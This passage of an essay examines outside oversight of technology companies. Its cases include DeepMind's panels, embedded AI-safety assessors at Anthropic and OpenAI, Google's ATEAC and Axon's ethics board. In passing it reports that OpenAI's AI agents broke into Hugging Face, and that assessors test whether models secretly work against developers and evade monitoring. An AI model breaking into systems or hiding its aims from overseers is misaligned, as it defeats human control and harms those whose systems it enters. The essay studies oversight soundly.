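Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* (2018) that the Streams team would join Google. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel had been designed for a British entity and was "unlikely to be the right structure in the future", because Streams was becoming part of a global effort. DeepMind kept the research work. According to Huppert, neither company set up an equivalent panel.

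Huppert thinks the panel's freedom to speak limited what it could learn. Members had a right to information about DeepMind Health, but nobody could tell them about Alphabet plans that required a non-disclosure agreement. In June they had asked the right question about Alphabet, but they could not learn the answer. It is unclear whether Alphabet had decided on the move by then.

Accounts of the panel's access differ. Techzine, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported disputes between the panel and DeepMind over access to information about research and products, the force of the panel's recommendations, and DeepMind's independence from Google. Huppert remembers that members could see any information they wanted except patient records. Both accounts could be accurate if the disputes mainly concerned plans shared with Google, but neither confirms this.

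### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, two AI companies offered outsiders more access than a part-time panel could use, in return for more confidentiality. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, office space, company computers and access to internal systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the evaluators can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic may share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason.

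Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what was removed. Clubic also reports that the six work under binding agreements and separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons risks, needs permission to publish.

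These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The details a company most wants to protect may be the ones readers need to judge its risks.

OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

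- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models during training.
- METR will carry out two assessments of alignment and monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
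- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check how models behave after training.

Depending on the assignment, assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. OpenAI may redact confidential information and, according to its announcement *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), request delays in publication. Press reports on Anthropic's agreement with METR mention redactions but no right to delay.

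Apollo published its terms with OpenAI, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

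The table compares the access each group had or has.

| | DeepMind Health panel | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Nine part-time members | Six METR employees | Team of six for four months |
| Documents and data | Almost everything in the division except patient data | Roughly what internal risk teams see | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
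| Contact with staff | Yes | Company encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved employees; others with OpenAI's involvement |
| Subjects | Chosen by the panel | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about models working against developers |
| Publication | Free; five working days' notice from 2018 | No company veto; narrow redactions | Redactions, possible delays and limits on using staff interviews |

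Embedded assessors can learn about plans early because they work alongside the people making them. But the companies mainly promise access, which is different from a right to comment on a plan before the company decides.

The assessors also have much more time. If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will provide about 500 person-days, roughly ten times what the part-time board in the example has in a year, all for one group of risks at one company. Six people may still be too few for broader work. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the METR team to spend most of its effort keeping up with the volume of internal documents. Krell's work in security gives him an interest in more auditing,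 but the numbers support his argument.

Even specialist evaluators examine few individual releases. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of one OpenAI model in November 2025, another in June 2026 and an Anthropic model in September 2026, with none in between. An advisory board would do better to read such assessments and ask the company about them than to try to repeat the work.

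NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reported criticism that OpenAI's programme gave evaluators much less access than the company had promised. In September 2026, after details emerged of how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, chief executive Sam Altman said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assignments were very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

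Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the assessors had "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" OpenAI's researchers use. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they hear informally.

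The access OpenAI gives each group may well be enough for the specific questions they have agreed on. Apollo does not need every Slack message to test whether a monitoring system catches a misbehaving model. But the critics are right that these groups see less than an employee can, and narrow assignments make it harder to find a problem that nobody thought to include.

### Three dismissals and the willingness to talk

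Employees must also be willing to speak to outsiders. On October 9, 2026, five weeks before it announced its assessors, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), reported both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

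The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. NPR describes him as OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face incident. In a joint letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Korbak later called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

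It is unclear from the public evidence which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish someone for mishandling secrets, even someone who works on safety. But the effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right. An engineer who has watched a colleague lose a job after a dispute about contact with an evaluator has reason to be careful, particularly if it is unclear which conversations are allowed.

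OpenAI's approved list could make some of these conversations easier, because employees on it know that they may talk, but it could also discourage everyone else. According to NPR, if an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. Someone who wants to report a manager for hiding test results may not approach Apollo under that rule. Anthropic, by contrast, has encouraged staff to treat the METR team like colleagues who work on AI risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

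An advisory board has a harder task than embedded assessors because its members may visit only four times a year and most employees will never meet them. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board could act as a contact point for whistleblowers, but only if employees trust it and know it is committed to protecting them. They also want at least one board member to have relevant experience, since a mishandled report could make things worse. A board that wants to hear from engineers therefore needs a channel that bypasses their managers and a company promise not to punish those who use it.

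## Independence, and the charge that boards are for show

Members who have learned of a risky plan still have to tell the company what they think of it. If they are candid, they can lose their fee, their title, their inside view of the technology or the chance to serve again. Independence protects members by removing the company's control over those rewards. A company normally creates its own advisory board and pays for it, so no such board is entirely independent, though companies differ in how much control they keep.

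### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the members

A company that picks every board member can limit criticism by leaving out its harshest critics, without having to silence anyone on the board. According to Schuett and colleagues, Axon's directors appointed the first members of its ethics board. They favour having a formation committee with enough time and expertise choose the first members, and then letting the board appoint new ones. If the company fills vacancies itself, it can gradually change the board's outlook. DeepMind Health kept control of appointments to its review panel.

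Pay also affects independence, because a paid member who resigns loses income. Axon offered members $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and travel expenses. With two official meetings a year, a member who resigned would give up about $15,000 a year. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure sums, which would be harder to give up, though Meta reduces its leverage by funding a trust several years in advance.

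A member who hopes for another term has a reason not to annoy whoever grants it. Limiting members to a single long term would solve that problem, though the board would lose experienced people. Schuett and colleagues argue that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and that nobody should lose a seat over a substantive decision.

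Members can be frank only about subjects they are allowed to discuss. A company that writes the board's remit could welcome any criticism of its bias testing but exclude its military contracts from review.

A company's power to dissolve its advisory board weakens the board's every other protection. A fixed term, for example, does little to protect members once the board is gone. A board is harder to close if it is a separate legal entity with its own money and a contract, but Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to make such a strong commitment.

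Even with all these protections, board members may depend on the company or its industry for something other than their seat. Academics, for example, need research money. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger warned that large technology firms were funding university research to create an illusion of action. EUobserver reported that Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who advised the European Commission on AI, had extensive funding ties to such firms. Funding ties don't prove that anyone's advice changed, but a company that calls its advisers independent should disclose those ties.

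Employees depend on the company far more than outside advisers do, but they often know more about its products and may be just as worried. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher whom Google had appointed to an advisory council, spoke to its staff about face recognition. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019), she writes that they seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what the technology could do. An employee may know exactly where a policy is weak and still need an outsider to point it out, because the outsider's salary is not at stake.

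Some insiders are more reliable than others, however. Schuett and colleagues suggest that managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' too negative. They expect internal auditors and outside firms that check a company's work to provide the most objective information. A board therefore needs several sources inside the company, even if its own members are independent.

### Google's 2019 council

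On March 26, 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, or ATEAC. The council was to consider hard questions arising from Google's AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members:

- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist and privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University
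- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa
- Joanna Bryson, of the University of Bath
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state
- De Kai, a specialist in language processing and machine learning at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology
- Luciano Floridi, of the University of Oxford
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of Trumbull, a startup working in energy and defence
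- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank

The council's members were to serve for the rest of 2019 and meet four times. They were unpaid, according to Futurism. Google planned to publish a report summarising their discussions and encouraged members to share general lessons in their other work. Bryson writes that nobody intended the council to have executive control.

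Google chose the members, but Bryson's account suggests that it wanted frank advice. Staff told her they had looked for people who knew things Google didn't, came from varied backgrounds, would say exactly what they thought, and would listen and change their minds. As far as she could tell, Google had assembled "exactly the advisory council they wanted". If she is right, a company can choose its own critics and still get candid ones. But only Google's continued willingness to hear criticism would have protected members like these.

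The council lasted nine days. Most of the opposition concerned James. Acquisti resigned on March 30 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*). He said the council was not "the right forum" for him to do this work (Business Insider). On April 1 a group of employees published an open letter demanding James's removal over views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outside experts and advocates signed a petition (Common Dreams, 2019).

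Google closed the council on April 4, as Piper (2019) first reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. Google said that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions.

The two sides disagreed about what makes an adviser legitimate. According to an extract from the letter in Boing Boing (2019), the person who took credit for appointing James said she was there for "diversity of thought". On that view, a council should include outlooks that are rare inside the company, and Google had few conservatives. The employees replied that her appointment treated hostility to transgender people as a legitimate position in decisions that could harm them. They argued that AI's harms fall unevenly, so people from vulnerable groups should be at the centre of such decisions. In *I Wanted to Help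 Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) complained that she had been met with hostility.

Google made the dispute harder to settle by not explaining its choices. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* asked a dozen experts what had gone wrong. Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, noted that Google had announced the council without giving its criteria for selecting members. If Google had published the criteria that Bryson later described, James might still have lost her seat, but critics could have argued about whether she met them.

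The process also left members poorly informed about one another. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity group Project Include, called it "a huge mistake" not to tell members whom they would be working with. Bryson eventually received an email naming the others, but she was busy and put off looking them up. Telling members who else is on the board is a matter of candour as well as courtesy, because people who join a board also lend their reputations to its other members.

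Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, objected that the council had only one philosopher. He compared this with setting up a council on AI law and appointing only one lawyer. Bryson answered that ATEAC was not an ethics board and that Google wanted a wide range of knowledge. Her description fits the council's title, but Google had also asked it to consider problems that arose under an ethical charter.

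Several of the experts thought the council's design was too weak, regardless of who sat on it. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights organisation, wanted it to have the authority to refuse projects. Raicu doubted that four meetings a year could change the course of research or products. Yet Google's plan for the first meeting was a sensible use of a part-time council. Members were to spend a full day, at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them, testing a proposed policy on face recognition.

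Bryson believes the closure left people less safe, including the disadvantaged groups the protesters had spoken for. Adam Greenfield, a technology writer, told MIT Technology Review that he couldn't imagine such a panel's recommendations standing in the way of what the market demanded. Neither claim can be tested, because the council never met.

The closure is good evidence of how easily a company can end an advisory board. The employees had asked Google to remove one member, and it dismissed everyone, so members clearly had no security. But ATEAC had not yet given any advice, so Google cannot have closed it to escape unwelcome recommendations. It is unclear from this case whether Google would have punished members for being candid.

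The employees who signed the petition had no formal authority over ATEAC either. They still changed Google's plans within days because they had leverage that the council's members lacked. Google depended on the employees' work and could not easily replace them.

### The ethics board promised to DeepMind

Google had promised an ethics board before. When it bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology. The public learned of the agreement through a leak to The Information, a technology news site, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*. Three years later DeepMind still refused to disclose who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met.

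Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in January 2016 that the company had "convened" the board. He called it an internal board and said its purpose so far was to educate its members. When The Guardian asked a year later whether DeepMind stood by this, a spokesperson said it was important to bring in independent experts from outside AI. Hassabis may have called the board internal only because its discussions were confidential. Without names or terms, outsiders could not check whether its members were independent.

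The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the lack of news, telling The Guardian that the board was meant to focus on long-term issues, so doing the work well probably mattered more than doing it quickly. That is a fair reason for a slow start, but it does not explain why the membership had to be secret. By then DeepMind had named the members of its health panel and left them free to speak.

Confidential meetings with outsiders carried a risk for DeepMind too. A LessWrong *Book review* quotes *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, on a gathering at SpaceX that the reviewer identifies as a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. According to the book, Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans there, then used what they heard "to double-cross" Hassabis by helping to found OpenAI. The passage describes Hassabis's anger, and Musk also had his own worries about Google's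 attitude to AI risk. But a company has good reason to check whether its independent advisers might become competitors.

Google seems to have benefited from promising a board before the board gave any advice. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian that Google's offer was not the best financially. He believed DeepMind accepted it partly because Google had promised a neutral board to oversee and consult on its work, though he had not taken part in the negotiations.

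### The ethics-washing argument

Ethics washing means using the appearance of ethical oversight to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Applied to advisory boards, the argument has three premises:

1. A company gains trust by having an advisory board.
2. It gains this trust whether or not it follows the board's advice.
3. The trust displaces stronger oversight, such as regulation.

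The conclusion is that a board without power can be worse than no board at all.

This version combines claims from several authors, most of whom wrote about ethics initiatives more generally. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credited the term "ethics-washing" to a talk by Chris Marsden. He argued that ethics had become the new "industry self-regulation", an easy option for policymakers unable or unwilling to regulate. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. According to the abstract of a later paper, posted on The Living Library, those who do it also make no commitment to behave ethically.

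Both definitions of ethics washing cover a company that advertises its board but ignores the board's advice. They differ on a company that sincerely follows its board's advice but also uses the board to argue against regulation. Metzinger would call this ethics washing because he defines the practice by its purpose, but the later definition would not cover it.

The conclusion that a board does net harm also assumes that the oversight it displaces would have prevented more harm than its advice does. Let *a* be the share of harm that the advice prevents, *s* the share that stronger oversight, such as regulation, would prevent, and *p* the probability that the board displaces this oversight. On average, the board makes things worse when *p* × *s* is greater than *a*. If advice prevents 2% of the harm and stronger oversight would prevent 40%, the board does net harm once *p* exceeds 2 ÷ 40, or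 5%. These figures are invented, but even a small risk of displacement matters when the advice achieves little. If stronger oversight was unlikely anyway, *p* is close to zero and the board does little damage.

**Does a board win trust?** Public Seminar (2024) argues that one of the main functions of such boards is to reassure the public, customers and investors. Companies clearly think boards improve their image, since they publicise them. ATEAC is the best counterexample, because it brought Google a week of bad publicity and a protest by its own staff. DeepMind's board could not reassure the public while its members were secret, though its existence may have reassured the company's founders. A board can win trust, but only if the company chooses members its audience respects and tells people about them.

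A company can ignore its board's advice without losing trust if nobody outside knows what the advice was. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told MIT Technology Review that without more openness the public cannot tell whether a board is a moral compass or "just another rubber stamp". Daily Nous' *When There's no Fun in Funding* adds that ethical frameworks and advisers have multiplied so much that credible guidance is increasingly hard to recognise.

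The best reply is that a board can be set up so that ignoring it has consequences for the company. DeepMind Health's panel did this by publishing its findings. Members who can resign in public can also withdraw the credibility their reputations lend the company. The premise that a company can ignore its board without consequence is therefore much more plausible for a confidential board, such as Uber's, than for one that publishes.

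Wagner also allows for serious ethics work and lists six minimum criteria for it, including early and regular involvement of everyone affected, independent outside oversight, and openness about why decisions were made. A company must also explain what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. Wagner does not require the outside oversight to be public, and he does not list a veto among the criteria. An advisory board with firm guarantees of independence might help a company meet the oversight criterion, but it would not address most of the others.

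The premise that a board displaces stronger oversight is the hardest to support, because it requires knowing what regulators would have done without the board. Wagner gives an example of ethics talk crowding out responsibility. At a conference, a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved but took no responsibility for the Royal Free data transfer. Wagner writes that she blamed the British government. The example is less damning than it appears, since the Information Commissioner had found against the hospital, but Wagner's worry about ethics distracting from legal duties is reasonable.

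Metzinger's evidence comes from the European Commission's expert group on AI, on which he served. Of its 52 members, 23 came from companies and only four were philosophers. The group's final guidelines contained no non-negotiable "red lines", meaning uses of AI to be ruled out altogether. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* blamed industry for this. In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger described the broader talk of trustworthy AI as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy, but he also called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

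This group advised a government, so it is only indirect evidence about company boards. It is also weak evidence for displacement, because the European Union later adopted a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024. Metzinger could reply that the law might have come sooner or been stricter without the guidelines, but the guidelines may equally have helped legislators by giving them a first draft of what to regulate.

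Another reply is that companies make decisions before there are laws to govern them. Bryson argues that technology firms must comply with laws when they come but cannot "just sit and wait" for them. A board that reviews a face recognition policy in a country with no law on the subject does not displace any law at the time. The danger comes later, if the company cites the board as a reason for legislators not to act.

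In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) accepts that ethics washing is growing but warns against an overreaction she calls "ethics bashing", dismissing ethics and moral philosophy as if they were only boards, stakeholder groups and self-governance schemes. This limits what critics can conclude, because even if every company board were for show, people would still need ethical reasoning to decide what the law should require. But her argument defends moral philosophy and doesn't make a powerless board any more useful.

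### Uber's letter to Congress

A letter that Uber sent to two members of Congress on February 10, 2020, provides a direct test of whether companies use boards to fend off stronger oversight. It went to the chairwoman and the senior Republican of the House subcommittee on consumer protection and commerce, a day before a hearing on self-driving vehicles. Uber wanted a law with three parts:

- a framework to make NHTSA modernise its safety standards for the design of automated vehicles
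- federal preemption, meaning that national law would override state rules on vehicle design
- exemptions for safe testing and deployment

The letter then listed 15 changes that Uber had made since the Tempe crash. The advisory board came last, described in one sentence as "an independent panel of safety experts". Uber did not explain who had chosen the members, who paid them or who could dismiss them, so legislators had no way to judge whether the panel was independent.

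In the letter, Uber used the board to support its reputation while asking for limits on one kind of government oversight. Preemption would have applied before the federal government had finished updating its standards, so states could not have filled gaps in the federal design standards with their own rules in the meantime. Uber described the law as a way to give developers clarity during this period.

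But in the letter, Uber did not present the board as a substitute for regulation. It asked for new federal standards and wrote that the law would leave NHTSA's existing powers intact. A single national standard also makes ordinary commercial sense, because a company cannot easily build a different car for each state. The NTSB had criticised Arizona for weak oversight of road testing, but the preemption Uber requested concerned vehicle design, so a state might have kept the power to supervise tests like the one in Tempe.

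The letter also doesn't show why Uber created the board. LeClairRyan had recommended one in 2018, long before this hearing, and Uber would probably have asked for preemption without a board. The other 14 changes included two people in every car and working automatic brakes, which were better reasons for legislators to trust the company. To show that the board displaced regulation, a critic would need evidence that it persuaded a legislator or regulator to accept weaker rules. Congress did not enact the preemption that year.

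## How advisers exert pressure: publication and resignation at Axon

A company can reject even frank advice from independent members, but an advisory board can influence executives through persuasion or pressure. It can persuade them by changing what they believe, for example by showing them that a product fails more often than they thought. If executives still think the board is wrong, pressure can work by making the consequences of ignoring its advice worse.

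A critical report can both persuade executives and put pressure on them, but the distinction helps to predict how long the effect will last. Persuaded executives will keep to a decision without outside scrutiny, at least while they stay in their jobs and the facts that convinced them stay true. Executives who only gave in to pressure have a motive to try again when the pressure fades.

### A simple model of pressure

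Suppose a board advises against a release and persuades nobody. Let *g* be the company's gain from ignoring the advice, *p* the chance that the disagreement becomes public, and *c* the cost to the company if it does, in lost sales, departing staff or trouble with regulators. If executives care only about the company's interests, they follow the advice when

*g* < *p* × *c*

Suppose a release is worth an extra $4 million to a company and a public row over it would cost $20 million. If the board advises in private, as Uber's did, there might be a 10% chance that the advice leaks and causes a row. The expected cost of ignoring the board is 0.1 × $20 million = $2 million, which is less than the gain, so the company goes ahead. If the board publishes its advice by default, the chance of a row rises to perhaps 95% and the expected cost to $19 million, so the company follows the advice. The company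 breaks even when the chance of a row is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%.

The table adds two more cases. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Gain from ignoring advice | Chance of publicity | Cost of publicity | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | $4 million | 10% | $20 million | $2 million | Company ignores it |
| Publication by default | $4 million | 95% | $20 million | $19 million | Company follows it |
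| Private advice that partly persuades | $1 million | 10% | $20 million | $2 million | Company follows it |
| Publication, very valuable product | $30 million | 95% | $20 million | $19 million | Company ignores it |

In the third case, the board has convinced executives that the release would earn much less than they hoped, so even a small risk of a leak is enough to stop it. In the last case, the product is so valuable that the company would release it even if publicity were certain.

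With these numbers, publication changes the decision only when the gain is between $2 million and $19 million. If the gain is larger, members have to make the publicity more costly to influence the decision. They can do this by resigning together, because a mass resignation attracts more attention than a critical report.

Executives act on their own estimates of all three quantities, which can be wrong. The harm from publicity also depends on the audience. Axon sells mainly to police forces, which may care less about criticism from civil liberties lawyers than the parents of ChatGPT's teenage users would. Freedom to publish can also reduce a board's access to the company, as Huppert thought it did at DeepMind Health, and so give the board fewer chances to persuade.

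### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon makes Taser electric-shock weapons and is the dominant American supplier of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an AI Ethics Board with eight members, including computer scientists, privacy specialists, a police chief and a sheriff. Another member was Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University who later chaired the board. In *AI Ethics Board meets for the first time today*, Axon said it would publish one or two reports a year on the board's work, so any subject they covered would almost certainly become public.

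In its first report, in 2019, the board advised against face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). A false match could lead an armed officer to mistake a passer-by for a wanted criminal. Axon agreed not to put the technology on its cameras. Rick Smith, its founder and chief executive, said face matching raised "serious ethical concerns" and had technological limitations.

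Smith's explanation suggests that the board persuaded him. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* quotes him giving much the same reason six years later, that the technology had not been ready for responsible use. But Axon was also under outside pressure. The Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reports that a backlash from civil liberties advocates and a wider debate about racial injustice helped push Axon and large technology firms to pause sales of face recognition to police. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, has also held back from using face recognition to identify people proactively, and it did so without Axon's board.

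Following the advice probably also cost Axon little. Studies had found that face recognition made more mistakes with people of some races, ages and sexes, and that it worked less well on live video than on posed photographs. A product with those faults might have earned Axon little and exposed it to lawsuits. The board deserves some credit for the decision, but modest pressure may have been enough to persuade Axon.

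In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the board's members also claimed credit for other changes. Axon withdrew a new software tool that collected data from social media. It promoted legislation to control licence plate readers, which record the movements of passing cars. It also set up a Community Advisory Coalition of local leaders after the board insisted that Axon's ultimate customer should be the community, not the police.

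Members had some reason to exaggerate, since they had lent Axon their reputations and would want that to have achieved something. But they wrote this list while denouncing the company, so they were not trying to flatter it. The withdrawal of the social media tool is the most impressive item because it was a deployment decision. The coalition was another advisory group and gave communities no power over what Axon sold.

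Axon had sometimes rejected the board's advice, and the members had stayed. They accepted that they were "advisory only", but in return they expected Axon to ask them first.

### The drone announcement

Axon told the board about its idea for a Taser-equipped drone more than a year before announcing it, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022). Police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board worried that police would misuse the drone, that it would lead them to use force more often, and that the harm would fall disproportionately on communities of colour and other overpoliced communities.

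Axon gave the board early notice of the proposal and time to deliberate. In the spring of 2022, the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited pilot. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need. Then they began writing a public report on the proposal and their discussions.

In late May, a gunman attacked Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. Less than ten days later, on June 2, Smith announced that Axon had started developing armed drones to stop mass shootings. The company planned to place them in schools and other public buildings, along with live-streaming surveillance cameras. Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers, which sit unused until an emergency.

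The board had never considered using drones against mass shooters, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. It had also warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance. Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board. The board's operating principles required that consultation, but Axon went ahead without it. Members learned of the announcement a few days beforehand and pleaded with the company to hold back, but this could not replace a proper review of a very different plan.

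Smith defended his haste in interviews with the Associated Press, reported in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He said he was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police in Uvalde, who had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman. He believed the drone could save lives and wanted the public to discuss it. He rejected the charge from many board members that he was exploiting the tragedy.

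Friedman agreed that school shootings were a crisis, but he asked why the announcement was so urgent when Axon's own best estimate was that it would need a couple of years to produce anything. This objection is strong because a few weeks of consultation would not have delayed a working drone by much, and Smith could have started his public discussion by publishing the board's report.

Smith must have known that the board's opposition would become public, since members were already working on the report. Under the model, he went ahead either because he underestimated the harm this would do or because he thought the drone was worth it. There is good evidence that he valued the idea highly. In his 2019 book *The End of Killing*, he imagined police using a Taser drone to stop a gunman at a daycare centre within two seconds. The board had spent more than a year on the proposal without talking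 him out of it. If he thought the drone would save children's lives, he would have seen bad publicity as a minor concern.

He may also have expected the members to stay, since they had put up with rejection before. On June 6, nine of them resigned, writing that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

Nine members resigned, though only eight had voted against the pilot, which suggests that the members objected to how Axon had treated them as well as to the weapon. Sources disagree on the board's size. The vote in the resignation statement adds up to 12, and The Markup also counts 12 members, but the Policing Project counted 13 in its press release. If the board had 12 members, at least one who had supported the pilot must have resigned, but if it had 13, the ninth person to resign may not have voted.

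Axon paused the project the same day. Smith said the announcement was meant to start a conversation and that the discussion had helped Axon better understand the issues. He regretted that the members had left before the company could address their technical questions.

The timing makes it likely that the resignations of nine advisers, who had no formal authority over Axon, contributed to the pause. There was other pressure too, since the announcement had caused alarm for four days and the board had already issued a rare public rebuke. But Smith, the founder, had personally announced the project and had defended it against that criticism. The new development on June 6 was the departure of most of his advisers.

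### Why members can resign only once

A threat to resign can influence many decisions, as long as the company believes it and nobody carries it out. Once members resign, the company has already suffered the bad publicity, so the threat no longer influences it.

Advisers who resign also lose their access to the company's plans. The departing members wrote that the board had given them an "unparalleled view" of what makers of police technology were building and, more importantly, what they were considering building. The members had used this knowledge to inform legislators, campaigners and police departments. By leaving, they gave up the early warning that had let them study the drone for more than a year before the public heard of it.

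Suppose members believe that resigning has a 50% chance of reversing a bad decision, while staying would give them a 10% chance of changing each of the next 20 decisions. On average, staying would change 20 × 0.1 = 2 decisions and resigning would change 0.5, so they should stay unless this decision matters more than four times as much as a typical later one. If they conclude that the company has stopped listening and the 10% is really 1%, staying would change only 0.2 decisions and they should resign. The Axon members seem to have reasoned in roughly this way. They could accept being overruled, but they were unlikely to get many more chances to influence a company that ignored its duty to consult them.

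If advisers resigned one at a time, they would preserve some access, and those who remained could still threaten to leave. This would also put less pressure on the company, which can dismiss one departure as a personal matter. Publication is better for routine disagreements because a board can publish repeated critical reports without its members giving up their seats.

Former members can still speak. In January 2023 the group that had resigned published a report on armed drones, with recommendations that Axon, its customers and legislators could use:

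- Drones should meet minimum standards of accuracy and safety.
- Local lawmakers should approve their use, and police departments should have written policies on it.
- A human should always make the decision to use force.

The group also warned that an operator who sees people only as figures on a screen may feel less responsible for hurting them. It added that systems triggered by the sound of gunfire could make mistakes, and that more surveillance in schools could lead to more punishment for minor offences. These warnings are useful to public debate, but the group's members were now outsiders, so they could criticise the plans Axon had disclosed but had no way to ask about the rest.

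### Axon after the resignations

Axon remained interested in armed robots after the pause. In April 2023 the company said that "on a longer time horizon" it saw opportunities for robots with less-lethal weapons, though the idea was still at an early stage. That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and unmanned ground vehicles. Sky-Hero had already fitted some of its machines with a device as loud as a semiautomatic rifle, meant to work like a flashbang grenade. The purchase alone does not show that Axon planned to arm Sky-Hero's drones, since police also use unarmed drones to look inside buildings.

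In September 2023 an Axon spokesperson told The Markup that the company was still exploring the Taser drone and had nothing for sale. The spokesperson said interest was highest in areas of public safety where the drone could save the lives of officers and the public, but did not directly answer a question about demand from school districts. The resignations may therefore have had a more lasting effect on the plan for schools than on the drone.

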